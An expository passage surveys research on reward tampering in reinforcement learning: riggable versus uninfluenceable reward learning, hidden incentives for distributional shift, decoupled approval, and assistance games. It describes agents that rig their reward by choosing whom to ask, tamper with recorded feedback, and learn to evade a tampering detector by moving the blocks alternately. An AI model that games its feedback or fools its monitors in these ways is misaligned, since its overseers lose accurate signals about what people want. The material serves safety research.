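The labels that corrected the Atari reward models came from a program, and the agents could not change how it assigned them. People are easier to influence. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant can raise its ratings by becoming more useful or by gradually making the user easier to please.

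Suppose the robot arm has to find out whether a customer wants plugs seated quickly or gently, and both are equally likely. Quick work can earn 10 points under the "quick" reward, but gentle work can earn 4 under the "gentle" reward. The arm can ask one person, and the training program then adopts whichever reward that person names. The customer answers truthfully, so an arm that asks the customer expects (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 points. The floor manager always says "quickly", so an arm that asks the manager gets 10 points every time. An arm that maximises its learned reward will ask the manager. If quick work is worth nothing to a customer who wanted gentle work, that arm averages only 5 points when scored by what customers want.

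### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define this problem precisely. They treat reward learning as a rule that gives each candidate reward $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$, where $h$ is the full history of what the agent did and observed. Averaging the candidates with these probabilities gives one combined reward, $e(h)$. The learning process is *unriggable* if

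$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The arm's process is riggable, because asking the customer leads on average to an even mixture of the two rewards, while asking the manager always leads to the quick one.

A stricter property is that the agent's actions can reveal the right reward but never determine it. Let $\mu$ be a complete description of how the world would respond to the agent, including what each person would answer. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there are probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that

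$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The banker reward allows 10 points and the doctor reward 1. What the child believes about the parents decides which property holds:

- The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. The process is uninfluenceable, since either parent reveals the same fact.
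- Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whomever the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career.
- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, and the child is simply choosing a reward.

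Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same combined rewards, and therefore the same best policy, if they can enlarge the set of possible worlds. But the constructed rewards can be odd. In the second case above, if both parents would say "banker", the constructed reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

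An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it earns its reward if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will do this, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

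A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores lower than another under every candidate reward. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point under either reward, and the child knows both parents' answers. The child still asks her and gets 9 points, because asking the father leads to a reward that gives only 1. Yet the banker reward and the doctor reward both score asking the father higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens with an unriggable process, and that for every riggable one, some relabelling of the candidate rewards makes it happen.

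### Fixing the reward by what would have happened

Their remedy is to choose a default policy $\pi_0$ in advance and define the right reward as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R\mid\mu) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in it. For the robot arm, the default could be to ask the customer. Asking the manager then provides no information about the right reward, and the best the arm can expect is 7 points.

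Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a small grid, where an agent could walk to the mother, the father, a pile of money or a stethoscope. Every step cost 0.1 points. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so they counted her answer as correct:

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's expected reward | Standard agent's true reward | Agent with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
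| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only hearing it changes the reward. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes for the money, because half of the banker reward still counts as long as it hasn't asked. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The agent with the remedy wins partly by definition, since its default also determines which answer is correct. The standard agent's mistakes are therefore more informative.

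This dependence on the default is also a weakness. If the default is to ask the manager, the reward will be fixed at "quickly" for every customer. The agent also has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, which is easy on a grid but hard with real people. Armstrong and colleagues add that someone has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" rigorously beforehand. They also expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for joint training, because one of the main reasons to use it is that people can correct the reward model during the run.

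### When an action gets credit for changing the reward

The standard agents on the grid used Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action. They didn't plan ahead, but they learned to rig the process because a single episode covered both the question and the work that followed it, so the estimated value of choosing a parent included the reward that choice led to.

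Ordinary policy-gradient training is less exposed to this problem because each update treats the current reward model as fixed. Suppose the arm's reward model gives 5 points for quick work. The arm earns 5 points whether it asks the manager or the customer before working quickly, so the update favours neither question. Overnight, the answers change the reward model, and the next day quick work earns 10 points. But it earns 10 no matter whom the arm asks that day, so asking the manager still gets no credit. An agent that planned over its future reward would compare the two days and ask the manager on purpose.

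PEBBLE's rescoring of stored experience has a similar effect, since one reward model then scores all the recordings. Uesato and colleagues also describe a 2018 design by Everitt that deliberately keeps practice from affecting the real reward model. The program fits a reward model and an environment model to past observations and optimises the policy only against these models.

This protection weakens when one attempt spans a reward update. If the reward model changes halfway through a long task, the attempt's total includes points from the new model, and training credits an early question to the manager with those points. The policy can also change its future data without any incentive to do so, for example when its responses lose their variety. The data term in the nested formulation can also give the reward model, rather than the policy, an incentive to shape the data.

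### Training that rewards a change in the data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when a learner acts on such an incentive even though its own updates account only for the present. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Causing such a shift can be the whole purpose of a system, as with a collision alarm that prevents the crashes it predicts. An incentive to cause a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training.

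Their main test is a repeated game in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains a learner half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with a policy-gradient method that counted only the current reward, so the learners were meant to defect. A learner that cooperated would be giving up reward now to improve its future situation. With this method alone, the learners almost never settled on cooperation.

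The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and varies their learning rates. The rewards and the learners' own updates stayed the same, but many learners now cooperated when the population was large and the intervals were short. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it starts from a better position, scores higher when the program compares the population, and is copied. Cooperation also appeared with a different outer loop, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over a set number of steps, but only when that number was greater than one.

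Q-learning could fail without any outer loop. Its estimate for each move is an average over past experience. If the previous move matched the current one in a fraction $q$ of cases, the estimates are

$$Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac12 - q, \qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = q - 1.$$

At $q = 0.5$, defecting looks better, with an average reward of 0 compared with −0.5 for cooperating. At $q = 0.9$, cooperating looks better, with −0.1 compared with −0.4 for defecting, because the average mixes the effect of a move with the effect of the situation in which the learner usually makes it. In the experiment, 10 of 30 learners kept cooperating most of the time, but Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions to produce this result. Without those conditions, the learners always defected.

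The remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next and the cooperator gains no advantage in the comparison. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and a comparison at every step.

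Context swapping did not work in a simulation of news recommendation by Krueger and colleagues. Showing users a kind of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, perhaps because the copies of the user population grew apart and needed different recommendations. The simulated users were designed to change in these ways, so the results show that an outer loop can speed up such changes, but not how large the effect would be with real readers.

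Engineers create a similar outer loop when they repeat joint training many times and keep the run with the highest learned reward. Suppose the agent happens to ask the manager in ten runs and finishes each with 10 points, while in ten others it asks a customer who wants gentle work and finishes with 4. The engineers will keep a run in which the agent asked the manager, even though no policy had an incentive to do so. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the runs using human judgements instead of the reward models' scores. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case.

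### Asking about a different action

An action can also distort the feedback on itself. If the arm nudges the camera so that a tilted plug looks seated, the label for that same attempt is wrong, and even the most short-sighted update rewards the nudge. Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval* breaks this link:

1. The policy draws two actions independently, one to take and one to ask about.
2. The agent takes the first action.
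3. A person rates the second action in the original situation, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The update makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating that reaches the program.

Suppose the arm inserts the plug half the time and tampers half the time. The person rates inserting 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the program records. If the person always rates the action that the arm took, the program records 1 for inserting and 10 for tampering, and the arm learns to tamper. With decoupling, the arm tampers half the time whichever action the person is asked about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both ratings. The average recorded ratings are then 6 for inserting and 5 for tampering, which keeps the correct difference of 1.

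The general proof is short. Let $k$ be the action in the question, $\delta(k)$ its true rating and $c$ the amount that the action taken adds to the record. Since $c$ and $k$ are independent, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the tampering has no effect on average. It still adds noise because, in the example, the recorded rating for inserting is sometimes 1 and sometimes 11.

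Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the true reward, beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
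| Q-learning on the recorded reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

With Q-learning, switching to approval accounted for most of the reduction, cutting tampering from 78% to 26%. An agent that considers only the immediate rating tampers only when the blocks are close to its normal route. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had no reason to tamper and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid detection by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time.

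The main objection is that tampering may not change all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real situations, because an action may improve only its own rating. For example, an arm might persuade the operator that tilted plugs are fine. In the numerical example, if tampering adds 10 only to questions about tampering, its average recorded rating is $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the arm tampers, while inserting still gets 1. The update therefore discourages tampering when $p$ is below 10% and encourages it when $p$ is higher. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough at every step. The assumption may also not have held exactly in their 3D world, where tampering still fell.

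People also find it harder to rate an action that the arm didn't take, because they have to imagine its consequences. The experiments avoided this by taking the ratings from a network trained on the true reward. They ran for about 100 million steps, and at three seconds per rating, a person would need more than nine years without a break to rate them all. In practice, a reward model would have to supply most of the ratings, and the proof doesn't cover its errors on actions that nobody has rated.

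### Assistance games

Decoupled approval keeps the agent from learning to interfere with feedback, but gives it no reason to seek feedback. *Assistance games* are meant to prevent interference and also give the agent a reason to seek feedback. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes an early plan for making AI safe, which was to infer a reward from a large record of human behaviour and then train an AI to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 to address some of the problems with this plan. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

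Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 for merging the reward model and the policy into a single policy that both learns the reward and acts. Asking a question is one of its possible actions. In this setup, the right reward is a hidden fact about the world and the human's behaviour is evidence about it, so the learning is uninfluenceable by design.

In the robot arm example, suppose gentle work is also worth nothing to a customer who wanted quick work. Without asking anyone, the arm expects 5 points from working quickly and 2 from working gently. The manager always gives the same answer, so the arm learns nothing from it and still expects 5. Asking the customer raises the expected score to 7, a gain of 2 points, so the arm should ask if the interruption loses fewer points than that. If the customer is busy, the arm can first do whatever both kinds of work require, such as picking up the plug,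 and ask later.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people that comes with learning from their feedback. Whether they do depends on how well the assistant's model of people matches their real behaviour. If the arm wrongly believes that the manager passes on the customer's wishes, it expects 7 points from asking either of them, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid the manager. If it asks the manager, which loses it 1 point, its true average is 4, which is worse than not asking.

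*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found the same kind of failure in simulations where the human was still learning which options were good. In one comparison, an assistant that correctly modeled this learning improved results for all four kinds of imperfect learner. But an assistant that assumed the human already chose almost optimally could lead to worse results than having no assistant.

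Another objection is that the assistant may be unable to infer the goal at all. *AvE* (2020) points out that this is hard when there are many possible goals, or when nobody can easily list them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) questions whether people's preferences fit a single consistent score. Both propose training the assistant to increase people's control over their environment instead. The 2024 method rewards an assistant when the person's actions strongly influence what happens next and many outcomes remain within reach. This needs no model of the person's reward, but control is also only a stand-in for what people want. For example, a customer who just wants the plug seated may have little use for more options.

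Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the assistant has to plan for every reward the human might have and every answer the human might give, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues set out to scale the games up, noting that researchers had explored them only in simple settings. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times. They measure *assistance regret*, the gap between what the pair achieved and what the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight. In their setting, the human can observe the hidden facts that the assistant lacks, unlike a customer who is still working out whether quick or gentle seating is better.
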